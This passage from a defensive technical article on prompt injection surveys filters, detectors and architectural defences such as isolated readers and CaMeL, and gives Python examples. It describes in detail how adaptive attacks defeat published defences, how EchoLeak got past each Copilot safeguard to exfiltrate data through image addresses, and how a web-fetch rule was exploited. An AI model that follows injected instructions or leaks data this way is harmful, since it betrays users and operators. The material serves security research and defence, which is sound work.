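Both assistants resisted the hidden text that looked like an injection but accepted what looked like part of the quiz. Neither followed the hidden instructions to identify itself and repeat a line from *The Shining*, and Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as content, not as instructions. Claude mentioned that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and said it had included it for completeness.

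Howard ran the test only once with each assistant and version, so it gives no failure rate. Answering all six problems was also partly defensible, because a user who asks for a complete answer sheet might want every problem in the file, but this user had seen only five. In an article pipeline, a hidden paragraph could describe a second clinical trial, and the summary would report it as one of the paper's findings. A note like Claude's might also be lost, because a program that stores only certain fields of the answer may have no field for it.

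A pattern list would not flag a quadratic equation, and a person who read only the extracted text would not find it suspicious either. Comparing the text layer with the rendered page removes both the sixth problem and a demand for praise, because neither appears on the rendered page.

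## Filters that judge meaning, and what happens when attackers adapt

A filter must judge what the words mean to catch an instruction written in ordinary, visible letters. Developers have tried lists of suspicious phrases, trained classifiers that block a whole document, and models that delete only the injected passage.

### Phrase lists

Phrase lists, like the dozen or so patterns that OpenClaw logs, are fast and always give the same result for the same text. But attackers can reword their requests, and harmless text often matches the lists too, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they searched the web.

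*SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a more elaborate set of rules, which rewrites what an agent reads without calling a model. The rules replace forged chat turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and text that dictates a tool call. Another rule removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account. This would stop a familiar kind of fraud, but it would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that has changed banks. One rule matches the template in which a benchmark wraps its injections, so it will improve the score on that benchmark but won't stop an attacker who uses other wording.

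### Classifiers that block a document

Classifiers learn from examples of harmless and malicious text, so they can also catch wording that nobody listed. Many are versions of BERT, a small language model that can label text but not hold a conversation.

As with BrowseSafe, most of a classifier's alarms will be false if injections are rare. A simpler example shows which of its error rates matters more. Suppose that a pipeline processes 10,000 articles, of which 10 contain an injection, and that the detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless articles. With these invented figures, the average result is this:

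| | Articles with an injection | Harmless articles |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 |
| Passed | 0.5 | 9,890.1 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms, or about 9%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of the articles contain an injection, and the detector catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Because injections are rare (*p* is small), the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *r*. With *f* at 1%, even a detector that caught every injection would be right in only 9.1% of its alarms. Cutting *f* to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

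A person can check 109 articles, so this detector would be useful for choosing what to review. If it blocked articles automatically, the operator would lose about 100 legitimate articles to stop nine or ten malicious ones. The losses probably wouldn't be spread evenly, because a news report that quotes an injection is more likely to set off the detector than a football report.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) measured how blocking affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated mail, banking, travel and chat. With no attack under way, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks. This fell to 7% when a detector stopped the agent at every alarm.

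Long documents make classification harder because the injection is a small part of the text. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on texts of mostly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every document, harmless or not. Meta's PromptGuard flagged no harmless document but missed 50% of the injections in news stories and 93% in government reports. Splitting a document into chunks, as BrowseSafe does, should reduce the misses but cause more false alarms.

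Published error rates may not carry over even to another run of the same benchmark. DataSentinel gives a model a secret key to repeat, adds the document, and flags the document if the model fails to repeat the key. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on AgentDojo, DataSentinel flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and missed 49% of injections. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the same benchmark, with no attack, DataSentinel reduced the share of completed tasks from 81% to 37%, and attributes the drop to its many false alarms. Operators therefore have to measure a detector's error rates on their own articles.

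### Models that delete only the injected passage

A filter that removes only the suspect passage does much less harm when it is wrong. Four projects from 2025 built such filters, and each finds the passage differently.

PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to repeat it. The model may change a space or a comma in the process, so a program searches the text for the same words with anything in between. In Python, that comes to roughly this:

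```python
def remove(text, found):
    words = [re.escape(w) for w in re.findall(r"\w+", found)]
    return re.sub(".*?".join(words), "", text, flags=re.S)
```

A pattern this loose can delete too much. If the injection begins with a common word, the match starts at the first occurrence of that word and runs to the end of the injection. Replacing `.*?` with `\W+`, which matches only spaces and punctuation, would prevent most of this.

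How well these filters work depends a good deal on the model. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 didn't recognise the term "prompt injection". When they added a definition, the share of injections it missed fell from 60% to 16%, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. With GPT-4.1, both rates were below 1%.

DataFilter is a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that reads the user's request and the document, then copies out the document without the injection. Wang and colleagues took 19,000 pairs of a request and a text, inserted material from one pair into the text of another, and trained the model to reproduce the original text. Early versions sometimes made up a continuation after deleting an injection, so they added training texts that break off abruptly. In an article pipeline, the filter could still make copying errors, such as changing a figure in an article that nobody had attacked.

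CommandSans labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI system, and deletes the tokens that do. In one training example, a letter asks its recipient to post an application and tells his AI e-mail assistant to forward bank statements. The model learns to delete the sentence to the assistant and keep the one to the recipient, so it should also keep other instructions meant for people, such as recipes. Das and colleagues chose a small model that can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't simply order it to let a passage through.

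PISanitizer works the other way round, by telling a model to obey whatever instructions it finds in the document. The model produces a single token, and the program examines its *attention weights*, which measure how strongly each token of the document contributed. A model computes these weights in many parallel units, called heads, in each of its layers. For token *k*, the score is

*s*ₖ = maxₗ (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*),

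where *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight from head *h* in layer *l*, and *H* is the number of heads in a layer. The program smooths the scores, groups neighbouring peaks and deletes the highest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, in case there are several injections. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts an attacker in a dilemma, because the more compelling an instruction is, the more attention it draws and the more likely the filter is to delete it.

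In their inventors' own tests, all four did well:

| Filter | Test | Attack success without and with the filter | Effect when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor (GPT-4.1) | AgentDojo, best of four attacks | 54.5% → 0.0% | Flagged 0.56% of clean texts |
| DataFilter | AgentDojo, strongest attack | 42.5% → 0.0% | Tasks completed: 81.4% → 79.4% |
| CommandSans | News summaries | 61.5% → 3.5% | Not measured in this test |
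| PISanitizer | News summaries | 91% → 0% | Deleted 0.81 tokens per document, averaged over six datasets |

The rows are not comparable because the models and attacks differ. Small changes in the number of completed tasks also mean little. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so DataFilter's loss is two tasks. In the tests by Das and colleagues, the GPT-4o agent completed eight more tasks with the final version of CommandSans than without it, although there was no attack to remove.

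Geng and colleagues ran three of the filters on the same task, summarising several news stories at once with Llama-3.1-8B. They scored the summaries from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference summary.

| Filter | Score, no attack | Score, attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.05 | 91% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-4o) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 75% |
| DataFilter | 0.27 | 0.21 | 24% |
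| PISanitizer | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0% |

This comparison favours PISanitizer, because its inventors chose the test and wrote their own copy of PromptArmor, whose code wasn't public. DataFilter's inventors designed it for shorter texts. Even so, PromptArmor's 75% is far above the 0.47% that Shi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo with the same model. The attack was also crude. It counted as a success only if the answer began with words the attacker had chosen, so a summary that was too favourable to someone would not have counted.

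DataFilter did more damage to clean text when a task depended on details. When a model had to work out which of 30 paragraphs a summary described, filtering the text with DataFilter first reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33%. PISanitizer left the accuracy unchanged.

Several filters from 2026 use the user's request to decide what to remove. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) deletes sentences that are incompatible with the request, along with neighbouring sentences from the same passage. *CausalArmor* (2026) has a model rewrite a tool's output and keep only the facts relevant to the request. This makes sense for an agent looking up one invoice. A request to summarise an article helps the filter much less, because nearly everything in the article is relevant, including a sentence of praise that an attacker has added.

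### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

All the results above come from attacks whose wording was mostly fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with *adaptive attacks*, meaning attacks designed or optimised against each particular defence. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions.

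Their attacks share a loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of token would help. They need access to the model's parameters and are still unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that work.
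- Search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model produce variations of the best ones.
- Human attackers write and revise by hand. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The researchers attacked each defence with the method that seemed most likely to work. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop *jailbreaks*, in which the user himself tries to make the model produce forbidden content.

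| Defence | What it does | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the document in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | 96 to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
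| Protect AI | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a decoy task | Over 80% |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions under two requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The rates come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show which defence is better.

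Of the twelve defences, only the four classifiers and Data Sentinel filter the incoming text before the main model uses it. Spotlighting changes the text without judging it. MELON lets the model read the text, then checks whether the agent makes the same tool calls when asked only to summarise. None of the twelve removes individual passages, but one of the researchers on *The Attacker Moves Second* supplied Wang and colleagues with results for two filters that do. The search attack on AgentDojo succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor, compared with 100% against an agent with no defence.

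Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's aim as a routine step in the user's task, such as a company procedure. They contained no threats or instructions to disregard anything. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop many ordinary office messages.

The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing an article usually wouldn't. The search attack received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power. They say they weren't studying how hard each defence is to break. But anyone can download PromptGuard or PIGuard and practise on their own computer, where they can see the scores.

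### Why fixed test sets had made them look strong

With AgentDojo's own attacks, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same benchmark. These low figures aren't errors, but they answer a different question. If *a*(*x*) is the probability that text *x* succeeds, a fixed test of *n* texts measures the average

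(1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*(*x*ᵢ),

whereas an attacker is looking for the largest value of *a*(*x*) over every text he could write. A defence can bring the average down to zero by handling those *n* texts and leave the maximum where it was.

Defences tend to score well on tests because developers train and adjust them on the same families of attack that the tests use. The stock phrases in these attacks are public, and a classifier that has learned them scores well without having learned much about injection in general. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PromptGuard cut the success rate of one InjecAgent attack, which begins with a stock phrase about ignoring instructions, from 38.6% to 0.1%. Without the phrase, the same requests succeeded 33.8% of the time with PromptGuard and 34.4% with no defence.

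Inventors of filters try to attack their own work, but usually not very hard. Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with an automatic tool that evolves attack wordings, and the best wordings succeeded in 0.34% of cases. But those wordings succeeded in only 37% of cases with no defence, while wordings evolved against the undefended agent reached 70%. The search had apparently found weak attacks, so the low success rate is little evidence that the filter works. Wang and colleagues wrote attacks that addressed DataFilter directly. These succeeded in at most 1% of cases, but the stronger search later reached 83%.

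Das and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They gave expert attackers the source code of an e-mail agent protected by CommandSans, without the trained weights, and showed them which words the filter had deleted. The success rate was 34% without the filter and under 3% with it. Two tricks got past the filter. One was to put hyphens inside key words, which changed the tokens, but later training stopped the attacks that had used this. The other came from one attacker in the 360 submissions, who rewrote his instruction as a third party's compliance rule, so that it did not look like an instruction to an AI. Das and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach.

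### Retests in 2026

Later work mostly supports Nasr and colleagues, with lower success rates where the attacker made less effort. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a small attack model against eight defences, letting it see only the defended model's answers. Training against a strong defence is difficult because nearly every attempt fails, so the attack model has almost nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues therefore gave the rare successes up to about five times the usual weight, and rewarded variety when the attempts became too alike. They trained on 100 question-answering examples, then tested on 13 datasets that included news and report summaries. No defence both resisted the attacks and kept the model fully useful.

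*PIArena* (2026), a test platform on which Geng also worked, reports that plain attacks succeeded against his own PISanitizer in 4 to 11% of cases. An attack that revised its strategy for each defence succeeded in 86%, compared with 99% when there was no defence. Attackers can escape the supposed dilemma because the filter looks for text that works under its own request, while they need text that works under the operator's. Nasr and colleagues had found a similar gap in MELON, where an injection could tell the model to behave well if it was only summarising. In *PIArena*, plain attacks succeeded in 56% of cases against PromptArmor, the same as with no defence, and in 51% against DataFilter.

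PIGuard held up better in *CounterSteer* (2026), which allowed an optimiser six rounds to rewrite its attacks. With gpt-oss-20b as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 53% with PromptGuard-2 and 17% with PIGuard. With Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73%, 67% and 36%. Six rounds of rewriting is far less extensive than the search that reached 71% against PIGuard, so the two results can both be right. Nearly all of PromptGuard-2's failures came from the wordings the optimiser started with.

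*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller average gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Averaged across the defences on a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

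New filters still do well against attacks designed by their own inventors. *MINE* (2026), which deletes passages and needs no special training, was tested against an attacker who knew the algorithm and planted two passages on the article's own topic, one at each end. The attack succeeded in 4.8% of short documents and 23.2% of long ones. Given what happened to PISanitizer within months, these figures are best treated as provisional until someone else has tried to defeat the filter.

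A short test can also miss a late failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested direct injection. The strongest defences that relied on a model withstood 247 to 277 rounds of attack before they failed. A filter on the model's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

### Whether any filter can be complete

A filter that deletes the whole article catches every injection, so some people go too far when they conclude from all this that no filter can. The interesting claim is that no filter can catch every injection and leave the article usable.

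Part of this claim is provable. A filter that reads only the article must give the same verdict whenever it reads the same article. Suppose a page includes a sentence telling AI systems to praise a product. A news digest needs that sentence removed, but a researcher cataloguing injections, as Khodayari and colleagues did, needs it kept, so the filter will be wrong for one of them.

This affects ordinary text as well. AgentDojo includes an e-mail with a to-do list for the week, which the agent needs. Wang and colleagues found that an early version of DataFilter, which didn't see the user's request, stopped every attack in the benchmark by discarding anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones.

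Giving the filter the user's request removes this obstacle, but the filter may still lack other information. An honest supplier and a fraudster can send the same sentence about a new bank account in answer to the same request. *SPILLWAY*'s rule has to be wrong about one of them because the request and the text are identical in both cases. Somebody has to telephone the supplier to check whether the new account is genuine.

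An author who wants a flattering summary can leave out the failures and quote only admirers, so that even an accurate summary of the article is flattering. Such an article need not contain instructions, and a filter that looks for them should let it through. Blocking it would require establishing what is true, which is much harder than detecting prompt injection. The attacker's compliance rule in the CommandSans test falls between a slanted article and an explicit instruction, because it was phrased as a statement but worked as a command.

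It is less certain how often filters damage professional text. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that CommandSans may mistake the "shall" of a contract or a phrase such as "management directs" for an instruction to the model. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and Das and colleagues found no significant loss on ordinary tasks. *PARSE* also describes attacks written in the style of the surrounding document, with no grammatical sign of a command, and notes that CommandSans's performance on these is unknown.

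Determined attackers have beaten the filters they tried by adapting their attacks, so it is unwise to trust a new filter just because its inventor says it works. These observed failures don't prove that a filter with access to the request, the text and its source must fail often. We can prove only the narrower claim that a filter can't base a decision on information it doesn't have.

### How well newer models resist without a filter

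Newer models ignore most crude injections by themselves, so operators may reasonably question whether filters still matter. Geng and colleagues tested seven models without any filter. A fixed attack designed to replace a summary of news stories succeeded 91% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 1% against GPT-5. On government reports, the figures were 97% and 0%. The e-mail test that Willison reported and the paper-grading trials by Wanjura and colleagues also suggest that newer models resist crude injections.

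A model's resistance to prompt injection varies with the task. The same kind of attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 13% of cases when it was answering questions about research papers and in 68% when it was completing code. A filter that is unnecessary when a model summarises articles might therefore be worth having when the same model does another task.

Resistance also falls when the attacker can try again, as the revised injections in *BrowseSafe++* showed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), models attacked one another, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Argon resisted 87% of the attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

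That is a clear improvement on the undefended agent tested by Wang and colleagues, which a strong search beat every time, although the benchmarks and attackers differ. Good automatic attacks are also still hard to find. In the same paper, a publicly available attack broke two of 80 scenarios, and the researchers' own attack broke six with 25 queries each.

The low rates for crude attacks are probably the relevant ones for a news digest that nobody has a particular reason to target. A service that ranks job applicants or compares suppliers gives people a motive to make 150 attempts, and they can do so without access to the service. An attacker can buy access to the same model, guess at a request like the nine-word one in the example pipeline, test attacks privately, and publish only the version that worked.

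## Restricting what a misled model can do: the web fetch rule and isolated readers

Attackers who adapt get past most filters, so an auditor also has to find out what they gain by getting through. The measures below limit the damage after a model has followed an injected instruction, and most of them are ordinary code that the wording of an injection can't influence.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through a model:

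- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

An attacker can use a model to steal private data if the model reads content the attacker wrote, can look up the data, and can send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. Comet's assistant met all three when it passed the contents of a Gmail account to a stranger's server.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send data out, so the model might still obey the injected instructions but could not leak the data. He is suspicious of detectors that their vendors say catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker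 would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

The example pipeline has one of the three capabilities for certain:

| Capability | In the example pipeline | A change that would add it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Yes, the article | |
| Private data | Normally none | Putting the reader's interests in the prompt |
| A way out | Only if the website displays links or images from the summary | Giving the model a tool that opens web pages |

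The word "normally" is needed because `requests.get` follows redirects. A stranger's page could redirect the program to a server inside the operator's network, and the pipeline would then summarise an internal document for the public. The operator can prevent this by blocking requests to private network addresses, including after a redirect.

Schneider points out in *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* that a tool that loads web pages supplies two of the trifecta's three capabilities, because the page brings in untrusted content and its address can carry data out. Schneider, whose company sells such a scanner, adds that untrusted content is dangerous even without private data if the model can act, for example by changing a database. The trifecta therefore tests only for data theft, and the example pipeline can pass that test and still publish a false summary.

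### Anthropic's rule for opening addresses

An attacker can steal data through a page-loading tool, as Trail of Bits did with Comet, by having the model open an address that it has composed from his own site's name and the private text. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which it added to its developer interface in September 2025, blocks this step. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool's documentation, the model can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, a result from the developer's own tools, or an earlier search or fetch. In outline, the check is a lookup:

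```python
def fetch(url):
    if url not in addresses_in_conversation:
        raise PermissionError("address not in conversation")
    return download(url)
```

An address that the model has just composed isn't on the list, so the lookup fails however persuasive the injection was. Willison (2025) tried the tool in the Claude app for *Claude API* and couldn't make it open such an address.

He also noticed that many applications paste untrusted content into the user's message, as the example pipeline may do. This weakens the rule, because every address in the article then counts as one the user supplied.

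In July 2026, Ayush Paul disclosed a gap in the rule. The tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could supply the links itself and learn private facts from which ones the model followed. Paul tested this on the ordinary Claude chat, which remembers earlier conversations, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. In *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem. Anthropic fixed it by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

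It is unclear whether the fix also covers the version for developers. In August, the Japanese edition of Anthropic's documentation still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses, but the translation may have been out of date. A developer can check by asking the model to fetch a test page and open a link on it, then looking in the server's log for a request for the linked page.

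Even a choice between permitted addresses tells an observer something. One choice from *n* addresses reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, and *k* choices reveal at most

*k* log₂ *n*.

An attacker who could observe visits to all 20 addresses on a list could use three fetches to distinguish 20³ = 8,000 possible secrets. A limit on the number of fetches is therefore useful. Anthropic's `max_uses` parameter sets one, but it has no default value.

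### Lists of trusted sites

A developer can also restrict the tool to a list of domains, which Willison considers much stronger than the rule about the conversation. But the list and the code that enforces it need an audit too.

An older edition of Anthropic's documentation warns that look-alike letters can defeat a list of trusted domains, since a domain spelt with a Cyrillic "а" belongs to somebody else, and recommends plain ASCII names. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a different flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. Whoever owns `example.com` could pass that check by creating a subdomain that begins with the name of any trusted site. Version 1.0.111 fixed the check.

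Even a check that works correctly can allow a site that passes data on. OpenAI's coding agent Codex came with an optional allowlist of 71 common download sites, and Willison warned that any of them might provide a way to send data out. Users can also restrict Codex to requests that only retrieve data, which he thinks wise. This blocks uploads, but the address in a retrieval request can still carry data out.

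### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats, so strangers' e-mails can end up in the same prompt as company secrets. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single e-mail could make Copilot leak data from that prompt. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

Microsoft had not been careless. It had a detector for injected text and several further safeguards, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the e-mail got past each of them:

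| Safeguard | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep the e-mail away from the model | The e-mail addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links and images that point outside the company | It missed some of the notations for a link in Markdown |
| Content security policy | Let the browser load images only from listed sites | A Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch any other address on request |
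| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot had used | The e-mail asked its recipient never to refer to it |

The attack sent out the private data in the address of an image, as in Capitella's workout planner, but here that was a Teams address, which forwarded the browser's request to the attacker.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the user didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the e-mail. To make that likely, the researchers wrote a long e-mail with sections that looked like guides to various office topics, so that many ordinary questions would match one of them.

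Ravia accepts that the e-mail in the table's first failure was inherently hard to detect, because it read like instructions to a colleague. A programmer can fix the next two failures by making a filter cover every notation for a link and by removing a forwarding address from a list. Either repair would have closed the image route without any need to judge what the e-mail meant. Ravia nevertheless recommends a new kind of detector, which Aim had developed.

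Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, dates the full repair on Microsoft's servers to May, before publication on 11 June. Microsoft told Goldman that customers didn't need to act and that it was adding further defences. Its statement doesn't identify the safeguards it changed.

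Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It lists the flaw under command injection, the category also used in the record for OpenClaw's directory flaw.

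In May 2026, Willison described another Microsoft vulnerability involving images in a model's output. An agent's messages could contain external images, which an injection could use to leak OneDrive download links. These links work without a login, so an attacker could use them to download the files.

An article pipeline can avoid all these problems by displaying the model's answer as plain text, because the browser then loads nothing that the model wrote, whatever notation it used. Readers lose clickable links inside the summary. That matters little for a news digest but would be a serious drawback for Copilot, whose users need to open the documents it finds.

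### Readers without tools

EchoLeak depended on a model that had both the stranger's e-mail and the company's data in its context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison attributes to 11 authors from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, recommends designs that keep untrusted content and private data apart. It starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted content, the system must make it impossible for that content to trigger any action that matters.

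Its most useful design for articles is an *isolated reader*, a model without tools or private data. It reads one document and returns only values that fit a fixed schema, which lists the permitted fields and the values each may have. Ordinary code checks the values before anything else uses them. With a separate reader for each document, an injection in one article can't affect how the model reads the next.

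Suppose a service watches the news for events at its suppliers. It allows four events (none, recall, lawsuit, merger), three tones and a yes-or-no field for urgency. The reader can then return only

4 × 3 × 2 = 24

different records. An attacker may get the model to choose the wrong one, but he can't put a sentence of his own into the record, so no instruction can reach another model through it. The strict check would also have rejected the extra field in Capitella's workout planner.

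A single free-text field removes this guarantee, because it can carry the attacker's words. Schneider compares a model's output to laundered money, because it looks clean but comes from the same untrusted source. Many services could use less free text. A supplier alert, for example, needs a company, an event, a date and a link that the program already has, and code can build the sentence from them.

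### CaMeL

An assistant that acts for its user often can't work with 24 possible records. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps the separation but allows more flexible tasks. Suppose a user asks it to find the date of a conference on a web page and e-mail it to her colleague Tom:

1. A planning model sees her request but not the page. It writes a short program that opens the page, extracts the date, looks up Tom's address and sends the message.
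2. A second model, without tools, reads the page and returns the date.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a policy, such as a rule that confidential text may go only to people who already have access to it.

The page can't add a recipient or a step, because the program was written before any model read the page, but it can still supply a false date. The records in the third step work like runtime taint analysis, and the model's answers inherit the taint of whatever it read.

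In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about seven fewer than an undefended system, which completed 84%. Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an e-mail lists, a planner that hasn't seen the e-mail can't plan the steps. Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, the assistant will keep asking for permission, and users may start to approve everything.

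*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to write out the possible branches before it sees the screen. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on the benchmark OSWorld. An attacker could still change what was on the screen to steer an agent into a branch that the plan allowed but the user didn't want.

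Willison recommends both 2025 papers to developers, but notes that neither helps users who combine tools from different suppliers. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change the text shown to the user, which are the main danger for an article pipeline. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly say that it doesn't cover a false e-mail summary that leaks nothing.

### The example pipeline, redesigned

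The example pipeline doesn't need a planning model, because every article goes through the same steps and a programmer has already written them. It needs an isolated reader, a check on the answer and a stop before publication. This version reuses `visible_text`, `clean`, `wrap` and the list of tags from earlier:

```python
def process(url):
    article = clean(visible_text(url))
    prompt = REQUEST + "\n\n" + wrap(article, url)
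    answer = call_model(prompt, tools=[])          # isolated reader
    summary, tags = check(answer)
    doubts = new_details(summary, article)         # explained below
    db.execute(
        "INSERT INTO drafts (url, summary, tags, doubts) VALUES (?, ?, ?, ?)",
        (url, summary, json.dumps(tags), json.dumps(doubts)),
    )

def check(answer):
    record = json.loads(answer)
    if set(record) != {"summary", "tags"}:
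        raise ValueError("unexpected fields")
    summary = record["summary"]
    if not isinstance(summary, str) or len(summary) > 800:
        raise ValueError("unsuitable summary")
    summary = re.sub(r"\S*(?://|www\.)\S*", "(link removed)", summary)
    tags = [t for t in record["tags"] if t in ALLOWED_TAGS]
    return summary, tags
```

The browser that opens the page should have no saved logins and no access to the operator's network. If the website personalises its digest, a program can match the stored tags against each reader's interests afterwards, so that no prompt contains both an article and a reader's interests.

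The line that removes links misses bare addresses such as `example.com/offer`, so the website also has to escape the summary by converting characters with a special meaning in HTML so that the browser displays them as text. Some mail programs automatically turn bare addresses into links, so an operator who sends the digest by e-mail needs a stricter pattern.

Everything goes into a table of drafts, and an editor decides what to publish. The editor should compare the summary with the page as a browser displays it, not with the extracted text, because a claim that comes from hidden text will have no support on the displayed page. If a check raises an error, the article should go to that editor instead of disappearing.

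Review takes more time than any other measure here. At two minutes per article, 500 articles a day would take almost 17 hours. Editors of a large digest will have to review only some of the articles, and can use a detector to choose which. They may also fall into the habit of approving everything. The operator can measure this by occasionally inserting summaries known to be false and counting how many the editors stop.

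### Checking the summary against the article

Code can point the editor to details that the model may have invented. This function lists the numbers and capitalised words in a summary that don't occur in the article:

```python
TOKEN = r"\d+(?:[.,]\d+)*|\w+"

def new_details(summary, article):
    known = {t.lower() for t in re.findall(TOKEN, article)}
    return [
        t for t in re.findall(TOKEN, summary)
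        if (t[0].isdigit() or t[0].isupper()) and t.lower() not in known
    ]
```

The function catches a changed figure or a company that the article never mentions. It raises some false alarms, for example when a summary begins with a word that the article doesn't contain or rounds 1,983 to 2,000. It misses a false sentence made of words from the article, such as one that swaps the plaintiff and the defendant.

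A stronger check requires the model to return a supporting passage for every sentence of the summary. Code can confirm that each passage occurs in the article. A second isolated reader then receives one sentence and its passage, and answers only whether the passage supports the sentence. It doesn't see the rest of the article, so an instruction elsewhere on the page can't reach it, although the attacker may have written the passage itself. This check adds a model call for every sentence.

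A summary can agree with the article and still be false. If a stranger adds a sentence to the article saying that a lawnmower is the best on the market, a summary that repeats it will pass both checks, because the claim is on the page. The summary should at least attribute such a claim to the article.

The checks also do not detect omissions. For example, an article might say that a mower cut well but lost its blade in three of ten tests, and an injection might ask for a summary about cutting performance. The model then writes that the mower cut well. Every word of that sentence is in the article and the passage supports it, so an editor will notice that the blade failures were left out only by reading the article as well.
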